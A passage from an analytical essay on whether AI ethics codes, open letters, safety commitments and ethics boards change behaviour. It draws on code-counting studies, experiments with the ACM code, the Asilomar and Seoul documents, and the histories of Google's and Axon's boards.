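Another explanation is that speaking out became easier. Connor Leahy, of the campaign group ControlAI, said that people had kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist and that there was now "a bit of a dam break". Mowshowitz calls it a preference cascade, in which people who had hidden their opinion express it once enough others have. Hubinger and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind had both signed the carefully worded July letter, but they joined the public discussion by saying that AI might kill everyone only after Coxon's post. Some signatories had hoped for this effect. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had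 signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary.

Speaking out had become less risky, which probably explains much of the rise from 13 signatures in 2024 to 1,134 on a single day in 2026, but we can't say how much. The 13 criticised their employers, while the July signatories made a request that two of the largest employers endorsed. AI had also become much more capable in between, and the break-in at Hugging Face had made loss of control easier to imagine. A cascade affects when people speak out, so the signatories may still be sincere.

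The testimony also comes from people with a reason to give it. Palisade admits that it recruited through its own contacts, that mostly people with something to say agreed, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. The New York Times spoke to a dozen employees, and Axios has not publicly identified its two dozen sources. Employees who think the danger is exaggerated had no letter to sign and little reason to call a reporter. Jasmine Sun heard less flattering motives off the record, and these are missing from the public comments on the letter, as one would expect when people write under their own names. We can learn from the testimony that fear and a sense of duty moved particular people to act, but not how many of their colleagues feel the same or what else moved those who spoke.

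Resignations remain rare compared with signatures, which fits the prediction that people will mostly do what is visible and easy. Grace Atwood of Anthropic complained in her comment that safety gets "momentary attention before it's right back to the race again". *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a more demanding step than signing a letter, which is to pledge to stop work on making models more capable once an agreed condition is met. Even if that condition were never met, the number of signatures would give a rough idea of how many people were willing to give something up. It might be only fifty, for example, even if a thousand had signed the July letter.

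## Studies of the codes themselves

A code of ethics usually appears under the name of a company or ministry, and its drafters rarely explain their reasons in public, whereas people who sign an open letter can say why they signed. Several teams of scholars have collected and read these codes, mostly to see which principles they share. Their results also bear on the claim that fear of catastrophe produces ethics initiatives, because drafters motivated by that fear would probably mention it.

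### How many there are

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) made the best-known count of AI ethics codes. No central list existed, so they gathered 27 documents from four web pages of links, 28 from Google searches for phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", and 17 from the reference lists of documents they already had. They added 12 more that appeared before they stopped looking on 23 April 2019. Of the 84 documents, 88 per cent dated from after 2016.

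In 2020 Thilo Hagendorff compared a smaller set of 22 guidelines (some later reviewers count 21). *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?* (Schiff, Biddle and colleagues, 2020) reported on 88 documents published between 2016 and July 2019. By the time of *Global AI Ethics Documents* (Schiff, Laas and colleagues, 2022), the team had chosen 112 documents from 224 candidates. Pairs of team members read more than 4,000 pages and marked each of 25 topics as absent, minor or major in each document, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021). Governments and other public bodies issued 50 of the first 88 documents but fewer than a third of Jobin and colleagues' 84, probably because Schiff and colleagues included many national AI strategies that deal only partly with ethics.

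Later collections are larger. By April 2020, AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020) held 173 guidelines, only a few of which had oversight or enforcement mechanisms. The organisation stopped accepting new ones in April 2024 because it had no money to maintain the list. For *Mapping AI Ethics* (2024), Gornet, Delarue and colleagues started with 730 documents and kept 436 that were in English, freely accessible, about AI ethics, and written to make recommendations. They considered only documents included in earlier studies or lists, so the true number of such documents was higher.

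*Unmitigated?* (2026), the newest count, was published in November 2026 and covers 539 official documents in which the world's largest companies discuss AI risks. Its total isn't comparable with the earlier ones because it includes documents about the risks that AI poses to the companies themselves. The OECD (2026) also keeps a live database of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, but the date of an entry can be misleading. For example, UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021, but it was added to the database in May 2026.

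The surge in ethics documents between 2016 and 2019 is well established, because Jobin and colleagues found it within a single search. Growth since then is much harder to estimate, because each team defined an ethics document differently.

### What the issuers wanted

Schiff and colleagues proposed six motives for publishing an AI ethics document, grouped in three pairs. The pairs concern the issuer's goals, its strategies for reaching them, and the impression it wants to make.

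| Motive | What the issuer wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | To benefit society and reduce harm | *Ethically Aligned Design*, 294 pages from the engineers' association IEEE, covering topics from human rights to misuse |
| Competitive advantage | To get ahead economically or politically | China's national AI plan of 2017, which calls AI "the new focus of international competition" |
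| Strategic planning | To guide change within its own organisation | Qatar's blueprint for a national AI strategy |
| Strategic intervention | To influence laws and other outside conditions | Microsoft's 2018 book *The Future Computed*, which argues that AI should mature before governments write rules for it |
| Signalling responsibility | To look responsible, whether or not it is | Google's AI ethics board, which critics said had no real veto and which the company soon abandoned |
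| Signalling leadership | To look like a leader in AI | Mexico's national strategy, which takes pride in being the first in Latin America to join an "elite club" |

An issuer can have several of these motives at once. A company might try to hold off regulation to protect its profits, or because it believes that early rules would do harm. The motives of looking responsible and looking like a leader correspond roughly to the theories of ethics washing and imitation, respectively.

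Schiff and colleagues arrived at the six motives by reading the documents and discussing them. They admitted in 2020 that they had no systematic method for inferring motives, and warned that stated motives might not be the real ones. Their typology therefore lists possible motives and can't be used to count how many documents came from each. In 2020 they declined to accuse anyone of merely signalling responsibility. The Google example comes from their 2022 chapter, where they report other people's accusations.

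In that chapter they also argue that some documents are difficult to explain without a real concern for society. One example is from the software company SAP, which wrote that it wanted "to help the world run better and improve people's lives". This is weak evidence, because a company that only wanted to look responsible could have written the same sentence. Elsewhere they make the better suggestion that an organisation willing to undergo costly independent scrutiny is less likely to be just signalling. Few of the guidelines in AlgorithmWatch's inventory would pass that test, though a professional society with no power over its members might fail it and still be sincere.

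All six motives in the typology belong to organisations. If a frightened engineer persuaded her employer to publish principles, the typology would cover the employer's concern for society, or its wish to appear concerned, but not her fear.

### Seven guidelines and a boiler

Héder (2020), in *A criticism of AI ethics guidelines*, studied seven documents that he expected to be influential, from the OECD, the IEEE, the EU's expert group, Google, Microsoft, an academy in Beijing and the US government under President Obama. Six include a rationale, and the rationales are much alike. The drafters expected AI to become pervasive and unavoidable very soon, and to bring both great benefits and serious risks. The OECD's list of challenges covers inequality, competition, the labour market, democracy and human rights.

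The drafters also thought they had little time. The EU's experts wrote of "an important window of opportunity" to shape the technology. None of the documents gives an exact reason for the hurry, but Héder infers that the drafters were afraid AI would become impossible to change once it was everywhere, which is half of the Collingridge dilemma. He also notes that none of them considered that AI might disappoint. This fear of acting too late resembles the one in the common account, but the drafters were afraid for jobs, democracy and human values more generally, and said little about mass death.

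Héder thinks much of the demand for AI guidelines would have arisen whatever the technology. Since at least the middle of the twentieth century, people have expected more and more control over new technologies. This control applied early on to weapons tests, farm chemicals and buildings, and later to biotechnology and nanotechnology. Now any important new technology attracts guidelines or laws. He sees AI guidelines as the most ambitious stage of this trend so far. For example, their drafters ask AI developers to make human well-being a main measure of success, whereas boiler manufacturers may pursue profit as long as they obey the law.

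Héder chose boilers because they were among the first technologies that engineers regulated with exact measurements. Steam boilers often exploded in the nineteenth century, and a single accident could kill more than a thousand people. By his account, an American engineering association drew up a code in 1884, and it became law, with all its technical detail, in 1907. Legislators could specify a boiler's maximum pressure in pounds per square inch. The engineers could reasonably believe that they had saved thousands of lives, and the code didn't seriously hold back the technology, though its opponents had feared it would.

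Héder argues that nobody can write an AI code in the same way, because AI is meant to let a machine decide things its makers haven't specified. Drafters can't list every bad outcome in advance either. They therefore give developers general principles, and the developers must work out how to build those principles into a system that makes its own decisions. Héder thinks this distance between the drafters and the machine may explain why so many guidelines are too abstract to be effective.

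He also proposes testing whether a guideline is specific to AI by replacing "AI" with "water boilers" and seeing whether the sentence still makes sense. The EU experts' rule becomes "Water boilers should neither cause nor exacerbate harm", which does. The OECD's demand that systems be safe throughout their life and the IEEE's demand for evidence that they work also make sense for water boilers. The rules that make sense only for AI mostly concern human oversight and the ability to explain a decision. If he is right, AI ethics documents consist largely of ordinary engineering ethics.

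Héder's argument explains why people expected somebody to write rules for AI better than it explains the timing. He notes that computers had overtaken the best human chess players by the 1990s without setting off a wave of guidelines, and he guesses that the recent wave came from AI that was more autonomous and more present in daily life. The boiler comparison is also a little unfair to the people who write AI codes. Engineers wrote the boiler code after many fatal explosions had shown them what to measure, while people writing rules against an AI catastrophe have no such evidence.

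### Looking for catastrophe

Catastrophe was not a main theme of the first wave of codes. Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 of their 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. Sixty documents also dealt with avoiding harm, which could include catastrophe, but the harm they meant was mostly discrimination, violations of privacy or bodily injury. Hagendorff found that accountability, privacy and fairness were the most prominent values, and he listed existential threats among the topics that the guidelines left out.

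Gornet and colleagues, whose collection also covers later years, sorted documents by keyword. About 48 per cent fell under fairness and 7 per cent under artificial general intelligence. The 7 per cent is a rough measure of concern about catastrophe, since a drafter could write about extinction without using the term, or use the term without alarm. Even so, the choice of keywords alone cannot explain so large a gap.

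Loss of control over AI also counts as a catastrophic outcome. In *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, Rudschies, Schneider and Simon found the theme of human control in 70 per cent of 40 guidelines from 2016 to 2019. But drafters usually meant something modest by it. The EU's experts wanted a person to be able to oversee a system and its decisions, and a bank clerk who checks an automated loan refusal could satisfy that.

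Rudschies and colleagues also compared companies with public bodies and experts. Companies were considerably less likely to mention avoiding harm, and none of the 12 company documents named freedom, dignity or autonomy as principles. Companies preferred principles that engineers could address technically or that the law already required, such as privacy and non-discrimination. If anxious employees had been the main force behind company codes, one would expect harm to feature more in those codes than in the others. Twelve documents are a small sample, but they suggest that lawyers and engineers shaped company codes more than frightened researchers did.

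Researchers' own institutions also produced few of the documents. Of the 84 in Jobin and colleagues' collection, academic and research institutions issued nine, and professional or scientific societies seven. Twenty-four address the issuer's own staff, members or field, but only one specifically addresses researchers elsewhere. Many of the rest are vague about who should act. *Hidden Agents, Explicit Obligations* (2025), a linguistic study of AI guidelines, finds that they state duties plainly but often play down or omit the people who must carry them out. Someone who felt that preventing a disaster was her own job would be unlikely to write this way.

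The reasons given in codes are public ones, so a code's content is imperfect evidence of why people wrote it. In 2018 a company whose staff feared extinction might well have left that fear out of its principles to avoid alarming customers or inviting ridicule. But governments had no customers to alarm, and Jobin and colleagues found that public and private organizations were converging on the same few principles.

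Language is another limitation. Gornet and colleagues and Rudschies and colleagues read only documents in English, and Schiff and colleagues required an English version. Jobin and colleagues could also read German, French, Italian and Greek, but found no document from an individual African or South American country. *Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics* analyses 200 guidelines from 2014 to 2022 and again puts transparency first, at 82.5 per cent, followed by reliability and fairness. Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI* describes what appears to be the same collection, which included documents in English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish. Adding Portuguese and Spanish evidently didn't bring catastrophe to the top. Documents that exist only in Chinese, Japanese or Arabic might differ, but these studies can't show whether they do.

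The evidence therefore suggests that fear of catastrophe was not the main cause of the first wave. Such fear may still have helped start it, by attracting attention to AI or by inspiring a few early documents that others then copied.

### From Asilomar to Seoul

One early document clearly did come from people worried about catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) grew out of a January 2017 conference at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge reported that all three of its co-founders gave talks or sat on panels at the 2017 conference (CSER, 2017). About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers later signed the principles.

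There are 23 Asilomar AI Principles. Principle 21 calls for planning for and mitigating AI's risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to their expected impact. Principle 22 requires strict control of AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. Principle 22 would fail Héder's boiler test. Under Principle 5, developers should cooperate so that a race doesn't lead them to cut corners on safety. Most of the others cover familiar subjects such as privacy, explaining failures and sharing the benefits, so even people who feared extinction gave it only a small part of their code.

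Others borrowed from the Asilomar principles without necessarily sharing the fear of catastrophe. Schiff and colleagues report that drafters in places including Australia, Britain and the European Commission acknowledged documents of this kind, the Asilomar principles among them. Malta's government announced that the principles would guide its AI strategy and described them as promoting "ethics, values, privacy and the common good". Catastrophic risk is missing from that description. If this happened often, counting themes in the codes would understate how much the fear of catastrophe contributed to the first wave. But Malta is a single case, and its government also said it wanted a competitive advantage.

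Seven years later, at the Seoul summit of May 2024, 16 companies agreed to a document almost entirely about severe risks. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company will assess the risks of its most capable models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It will set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and explain how it will keep its models below them. If it can't keep them below the thresholds, it will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

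The words "fairness", "bias" and "privacy" don't appear in the text, and neither do "catastrophic", "existential" or "extinction". The drafters used "severe" instead and did not define it. Ministers from 27 countries at the same summit were more specific and mentioned help with building biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The frameworks that followed are more clearly about catastrophe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve of them and describes them as policies on how companies identify, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks.

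The Seoul document also names the companies and lists what they will do, whereas Principle 21 of the Asilomar principles doesn't specify who should do the planning. The Seoul text is closer in form to the boiler code, because a threshold works like a maximum pressure. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", a phrase that occurs four times in the text.

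The claim that fear produces initiatives fits the Seoul commitments better than it fits the first wave. Yet two governments had asked for the commitments, and the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) says Britain and South Korea "secured" them. In that release, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs pointed out that her company had adopted its own framework the year before, so some of the work had begun before the summit. Statements from the other companies suggest they didn't all have the same worries. Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, welcomed the industry's growing attention to "the most pressing concerns" and named misinformation, data security and bias among them.

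The Seoul text includes no equivalent of Asilomar's principles on racing and self-improving AI. Employees of several of the same companies made those two subjects the centre of the July 2026 letter.

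## Experiments on whether a code changes decisions

Several researchers have tested whether people who are shown a code make different decisions from people who haven't seen it. This is a more favourable case than that of a company publishing a code that none of its engineers ever reads. In the two most direct experiments, the two groups' decisions didn't differ, though neither experiment was large enough to rule out a modest effect.

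### A code and eleven dilemmas

The better-known experiment is McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill's *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). It tested the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a computing professional society that was then updating the code for the first time since 1992. The participants were 63 students on a software engineering course and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

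McNamara and colleagues took most of their dilemmas from a programmers' forum, and others from an older study of business students and from two scandals. They tested 21 scenarios on nine graduate students and kept 11, preferring those the students disagreed on, because a code isn't needed when the right answer is obvious.

Participants read that they had just joined a fictional company as a lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was based on the ACM code, and they saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. In each scenario, everyone then chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

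One scenario was based on a lawsuit between two developers of self-driving cars, Waymo and Uber. A Waymo engineer had taken code home and soon afterwards left for Uber, and the companies later settled for $245 million. Participants chose between copying data to a personal hard drive to keep working at home and staying late at work. Most chose to stay late (59 of the 63 students and 88 of the 105 professionals), so the code of ethics had little room to improve their answers.

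There was much more room for the ethics code to change answers in a scenario modelled on Volkswagen's "Dieselgate" scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Forty-two of the professionals, or 40 per cent, were willing to write software like this. Of the 49 who had seen the ethics code, 21 were willing, as were 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

None of the eleven scenarios produced a statistically significant difference, either among students or among professionals. The result was the same when McNamara and colleagues counted only students who had opened the full code or spent at least thirty seconds on the company's background page.

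Knowing about a scandal seemed to matter more than seeing the ethics code. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would have written the software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would have. McNamara and colleagues suggest that linking developers' decisions to cases in the news might influence them more. That fits van Maanen's preference for detailed cases over principles, but the evidence is weak because nobody randomly assigned students to know about Volkswagen, and those who recognised the story also knew which answer would look bad.

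The second experiment, reported in *Codes of ethics in IT* (Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial with 225 information technology students and professionals. The researchers showed some participants a multimedia version of the 2018 ACM code, then asked about ethical dilemmas and the participants' own morals. There was no statistically significant difference between the answers of people who had seen the code and those who had not.

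The control group in McNamara and colleagues' 2018 study had also read about strong ethical standards, so both groups might have behaved better than people who had read nothing about ethics. Richards, Nazeer Khan and colleagues (2022) point this out in *The influence of ethical principles and policy awareness priming*, and their experiment with 260 university students included a group that got no reminder. The others read about either the university's computer-use rules or the ethical principles behind them. Neither reminder made students better at recognising breaches, although their comments suggested that the material had influenced their reasoning. This makes it less likely that the control group's reminder hid an effect in the 2018 study, though the students read about a university's rules and principles rather than a professional code.

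Later writers have overstated the 2018 result. McNamara and colleagues asked people what they would do but didn't observe their behaviour, and they warned that a larger sample might have produced significant results. Yet Hagendorff wrote in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) that the effectiveness of codes was almost zero and that they don't change how people in technology behave.

### What trials of this size can detect

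Suppose half of the people who haven't seen a code would choose the more ethical action in some scenario. The 2025 trial had about 112 people in each group if the groups were equal. In groups of that size, chance alone typically moves each group's percentage 4.7 points from its true value, and the difference between two groups 6.7 points. A gap smaller than about 13 points is therefore not statistically significant by the usual test. If the code really raised the share by 13 points, the trial would miss the effect about half the time. The true effect would have to be about 19 points for the trial to detect it 80 per cent of the time.

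For groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the smallest difference that a trial would find 80 per cent of the time is

d = 2.8 × √(0.25/n₁ + 0.25/n₂),

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance cut-off, and 0.84, for the 80 per cent.

| Comparison | Group sizes | Smallest difference found 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial, assuming equal groups | about 112 each | 19 points |
| 2018 study, all 168 participants | 78 and 90 | 22 points |
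| 2018 study, professionals only | 49 and 56 | 27 points |
| 2018 study, students only | 29 and 34 | 35 points |

McNamara and colleagues analysed students and professionals separately, so only the last two rows apply. They also used a stricter cut-off because they were testing eleven scenarios, which could raise the figure for professionals to about 36 points. They might have been able to detect a smaller effect by adding up each person's eleven answers, provided the code shifted most of the answers in the same direction.

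A real effect could therefore have gone unnoticed. In a scenario about intellectual property, 71 per cent of the professionals who had seen the code chose one of the two actions, compared with 50 per cent of those who hadn't. A gap that wide would occur by chance about once in forty comparisons. But with eleven scenarios, the chance of at least one such gap is more than one in five, so McNamara and colleagues were right not to count it as an effect. With so few people, they couldn't tell whether the code had changed minds or the group was unusual.

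Short ethical messages can have effects much smaller than 19 points. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* describes an experiment in which 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played an online game that gave them a financial reason to evade tax. Ten of the 21 honesty oaths tested increased tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. If a code changed yes-or-no answers by as much, researchers would detect the effect only about 10 to 25 per cent of the time in a trial with 225 people. They would need about 3,100 people to detect a 5-point effect 80 per cent of the time.

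The two ACM trials are therefore good evidence against a large effect. If seeing the code had raised the share of ethical answers from 50 to 75 per cent, the 2025 trial would almost certainly have detected it. The trials provide little evidence against a 5-point effect, which could still matter because it would mean 50 people making a different decision in a company with 1,000 engineers.

Earlier experiments in other fields also make it risky to conclude that codes never work. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found fewer unethical decisions when a code was present and two that found no significant effect. They modelled their own experiment on one of those two, a study of business students.

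### Passive and active exposure

Kluge Corrêa and colleagues describe their intervention as passive. In passive exposure, people are presented with a code but do not have to apply it to a case, argue about it or promise to follow it. The researchers recommend testing whether more active exposure works better, but they have not shown that it does.

Doctors also respond weakly when they are only given something to read. *Comparing a Mobile Decision Support System Versus the Use of Printed Materials* reports that a 2004 review found a median improvement in practice of about 8 per cent in studies where researchers only distributed printed guidelines. *What is the effectiveness of printed educational materials*, a review of research on primary care doctors, pooled 26 studies and found no significant effect on the doctors' behaviour. If Mittelstadt is right that principles work better in medicine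 than in software, a document would probably influence developers even less.

The oath experiment gives some evidence that active exposure helps. IESE Business School reports that two of the oaths worked better when people had to retype them instead of ticking a box. One of the two, which named the specific behaviour it was meant to prevent, was the most effective oath in the experiment. Oaths that appealed to people's morality or their responsibility to others did surprisingly little. Most AI codes state general principles, so they are closer to these less effective oaths.

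Ethics teaching is a more demanding form of exposure. *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) found that people who had taken a computing ethics course scored higher on a measure of their own effectiveness, but they were not randomly assigned to the course. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) reports that students' attitudes shifted on three of four questions after they took short ethics modules. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) points out that most studies of such teaching rely on students' reports of their interest in ethics, and only a few have observed students using what they learned.

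The same problem affects a quiz for people who already work in software. In *Raising AI Ethics Awareness through an AI Ethics Quiz for Software Practitioners*, Pant, Hoda and McIntosh (2024) ran two one-hour workshops for staff at an Australian company, 29 of whom took part in the study. After a 20-minute talk, they answered 13 questions about four invented scenarios and then discussed the answers. Before the quiz, 28 per cent said they were confident about making ethical decisions on AI. Afterwards, 86 per cent said they felt more confident.

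Pant and colleagues treat this as a rise of 59 points, but the two figures come from different questions. Someone who was already confident and felt slightly more so afterwards would be counted in the second figure, as would someone who went from no confidence to a little. The awareness figures have the same problem, since 72 per cent said beforehand that they were aware of AI ethics and 93 per cent said afterwards that the quiz had improved their awareness.

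The average quiz score was 89 per cent, but the worst answer to each question still earned one point out of four, so someone who answered at random would average about 62 per cent. Staff took the quiz only after the talk, there was no comparison group, and 18 of the 29 had no experience of developing AI. The study gives reasonable evidence that people enjoyed the workshop and thought they had learned something, but it didn't test whether they went on to build anything differently.

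### Measuring the work itself

An older experiment did measure what AI engineers built. In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied about 400 machine learning engineers, most of them students on a university training course and the rest freelancers. Each had to write a program that predicted people's mathematics scores from details on a job application, and the researchers tested the programs on 20,000 people whose real scores they knew. The students were graded on the task, so they had a reason to do it well.

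The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups. One got unrepresentative training data, and another got better data. The other two got the unrepresentative data and a short reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one of these also got a plain-language guide to correcting the problem.

The reminder, the part of the experiment most like a code, made the programs more accurate, but mainly by making their errors less erratic, not by reducing bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide did reduce bias, but most didn't follow it, and the programs from the group given the guide were worse overall than those from engineers who got only the reminder. Better data reduced bias far more, partly because engineers who had it worked longer hours.

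The reminder therefore changed the engineers' work without achieving its purpose. A questionnaire might have missed this, because an engineer who had read the reminder could sincerely say she would avoid bias and still write a biased program. The experiment also suggests that a safety principle may not be enough, since Cowgill and colleagues gave engineers a specific problem and a method for solving it, and most still didn't use the method.

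### Sanctions, managers and dissenters

Participants in the ACM trials had nothing to lose by ignoring the code. According to the ACM, its code serves as a basis for remedies when members of the profession violate it. But *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Kluge Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) notes that software engineers don't need a licence and that the ACM can't stop anyone from working. An employer can dismiss people who break its code. *Good apples in good barrels*, a study of how companies enforce their codes, reports earlier findings that strong enforcement reduces unethical behaviour, though from a limited number of studies. A company that dismissed people for violations might therefore get results that the ACM trials couldn't detect.

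The 2018 participants also had no boss or colleagues to deal with. The questionnaire asked each of them to make a private decision as a lead developer, whereas a real engineer usually has to persuade someone or refuse an instruction. Volkswagen's engineers raised objections to the emissions software with their managers but didn't take them to the authorities. They already knew that something was wrong, so a code that only helped people recognise wrongdoing would have been of little use to them. Researchers can better observe people under this kind of pressure in field studies, such as those reviewed in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026).

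A code might help employees refuse to do something unethical by giving them a reason to cite, which McNamara and colleagues mention as one of the benefits that earlier writers claimed for codes. An engineer who tells her manager that a release would break the company's published policy is in a stronger position than one who says it makes her uneasy. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff relies on this when it talks of holding companies to their safety commitments.

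A code could matter even if it affected very few people, because one refusal at the right moment could delay a dangerous release, particularly if colleagues then joined in. But if a code led one engineer in fifty to refuse, the groups would differ by 2 percentage points, and an experiment would need nearly 20,000 people to detect that difference reliably when opinion is evenly divided.

Researchers could test this more directly by having an actor play a manager who presses participants to approve a system despite an alarming test result. Half the participants would work under a published rule against approving such a system, and half would have no such rule. The researchers could count how many people objected, how many cited the rule, and how many kept objecting after the manager overruled them once.

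## Records of what organisations did after making promises

Scholars, journalists and disappointed insiders have compared some of the promises made by companies and conferences with what those organisations did next. Good conduct afterwards isn't enough to show that a promise made a difference, because an organisation may promise only what it already does. It also matters what the organisation stood to lose by breaking the promise, which in most of these cases was little more than its reputation.

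### Principles

De Laat (2021), in *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, identified 24 companies that built their own AI and had committed to principles for it. Nineteen had published their own principles, almost all covering at least four of five themes: fairness, transparency, security, privacy and accountability. The other five had only joined the Partnership on AI, whose members declare that they will try to uphold its tenets. De Laat then searched the web for anything the companies had done to act on these commitments.

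Fourteen of the 24 organisations reported no concrete steps to govern AI. Two had made their teams more diverse, and eight had set up an ethics committee, an outside advisory group or both. Half of the 24 had produced neither training materials nor software tools. Seven, including Apple, Samsung and Sony, had published nothing about putting the principles into practice.

Google, Microsoft and IBM had done far more than the rest. Google's What-If tool lets a developer change one detail in a person's record and see whether the model's prediction changes, and IBM released software for about ten methods of reducing bias. De Laat concludes that the charge of ethics washing doesn't apply to these three. That seems a fair judgement of their effort, but a company can release a tool without using it on its own products. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, most engineers who got a guide to correcting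 bias didn't follow it.

The principles may not have led to the tools either. De Laat points out that the companies gain from giving the tools away, since outside programmers improve the code and may become customers. The three companies' research on bias, explanation and security had also been growing since about 2016, two years before Google published its principles.

A web search in English can't find what a company did quietly, so fewer than 14 may have done nothing. The search also found that about ten of the companies had said publicly that AI needed government regulation as well as self-regulation, which the theory of ethics washing would not lead us to expect. But most of them wanted regulation to focus on high-risk uses, and a company could support that because it expected most of its products to be exempt.

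De Laat describes no formal penalty for breaking these principles, and members could easily leave the Partnership on AI. Four of the 24 companies had apparently cancelled their membership by early 2021.

Five years later, developers had a new place to put principles into practice. Many now write text files of standing instructions for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software with some independence. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, collected 40,079 of these files from 8,893 public repositories, or software projects, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Two language models sorted the contents using the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles and found at least one ethics-related statement in 39.4 per cent of the files and 61.5 per cent of the repositories. Human checks suggested that about 15 per cent of the flagged files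 contained no such statement and that the models missed about 11 per cent of the files that did, so the two errors roughly cancel out.

The 61.5 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because Gao and colleagues counted any instruction whose content matched a principle, whatever the developer's reason for writing it. The most common kind concerned accountability, and usually told the agent to get a person's approval before acting. Others told it to keep passwords out of its output or to admit when a step had failed. A careful programmer could write all of these without knowing about AI ethics. Some of the rules followed accidents, as the boiler code followed boiler explosions. One developer blocked a command for discarding changes because it had "caused work loss multiple times".

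The rules also mostly protect the people who write them. Gao and colleagues read 702 samples closely and found that 57 per cent named developers, project maintainers or other contributors, while 20 per cent named the software's users or society. None of the 93 files they analysed for fairness mentioned discrimination or bias, the main meaning of fairness in most published principles. These files covered matters such as translating menus and making software usable for disabled people. Fifteen files covered whether to credit the AI for its work, and six of them required the agent to remove the credit.

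Developers can enforce a rule on an agent by changing its settings to block certain commands. Settings files of this kind made up only 1.4 per cent of the files with ethics-related content, though the models may have overlooked rules written as code. The remaining rules work only if the agent follows written instructions, and Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents do. Their study is good evidence of what developers worry about when they delegate work to agents, but it doesn't show whether published principles influenced those worries.

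### Boards

Google announced an outside advisory council on AI on 26 March 2019 and abolished it nine days later. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019), a senior Google executive, introduced its eight members, including Luciano Floridi, the philosopher who classified the forms of ethics washing that same year. The council was to meet four times in 2019 to discuss hard cases under Google's principles, such as facial recognition. Walker wrote that the members' views would "inform our work", but did not say the council could stop anything. According to a post published by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2019), Google wanted the council to "stress test" a policy it had already worked out internally, and looked for members who would speak their minds.

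Google's employees forced the council to close within days. Inquirer Technology's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) reports that a group of them campaigned publicly against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and that the presence of a drone company's chief executive revived worries about military work. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) reports that another member, the economist Alessandro Acquisti, had already resigned in protest at how Google had set the council up. This supports Wiblin's argument that employees have leverage over AI companies, although here they used it against an ethics initiative that had no power to stop anything at Google.

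Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, kept its ethics board for about three years. Members met formally twice a year and received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine of them credited the board with getting Axon to keep facial recognition out of its products, withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media, and support legislation on number-plate readers. They may have overrated their own influence, but they were resigning in protest, so they had little reason to flatter the company.

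Members of Axon's ethics board resigned over the company's plan for a drone armed with a Taser. Axon originally proposed that police use it only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board considered this for more than a year and in May 2022 voted 8 to 4 against even a limited trial. On 2 June, about a week after a gunman attacked a primary school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop the drones for schools and other public places, with cameras streaming live from the surrounding area. The board had never considered such a use. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) quotes Axon's founder, Rick Smith, comparing the drones to fire sprinklers.

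Nine of the board's 12 members announced their resignation on 6 June, and Axon halted the project, as PBS's *Company halts plans for Taser drone* reports. Their public departure stopped the company, at least for a while, after the board's vote had failed to. In the Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*, a later report explaining their vote, the former members wrote that Axon "continues its push" for such weapons. In late 2022 Axon set up a new advisory council that comments on a limited number of products, and in 2023 it bought a maker of military drones.

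Axon also returned to facial recognition. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. According to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, about 50 officers took part, and specialists checked possible matches later at the station. Smith called the test "early-stage field research" and said the technology had become much more accurate since 2019, when the board persuaded the company not to use it. Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, wanted Axon to publish the evaluations behind that claim. He also objected that police agencies and their suppliers were deciding the matter by themselves.

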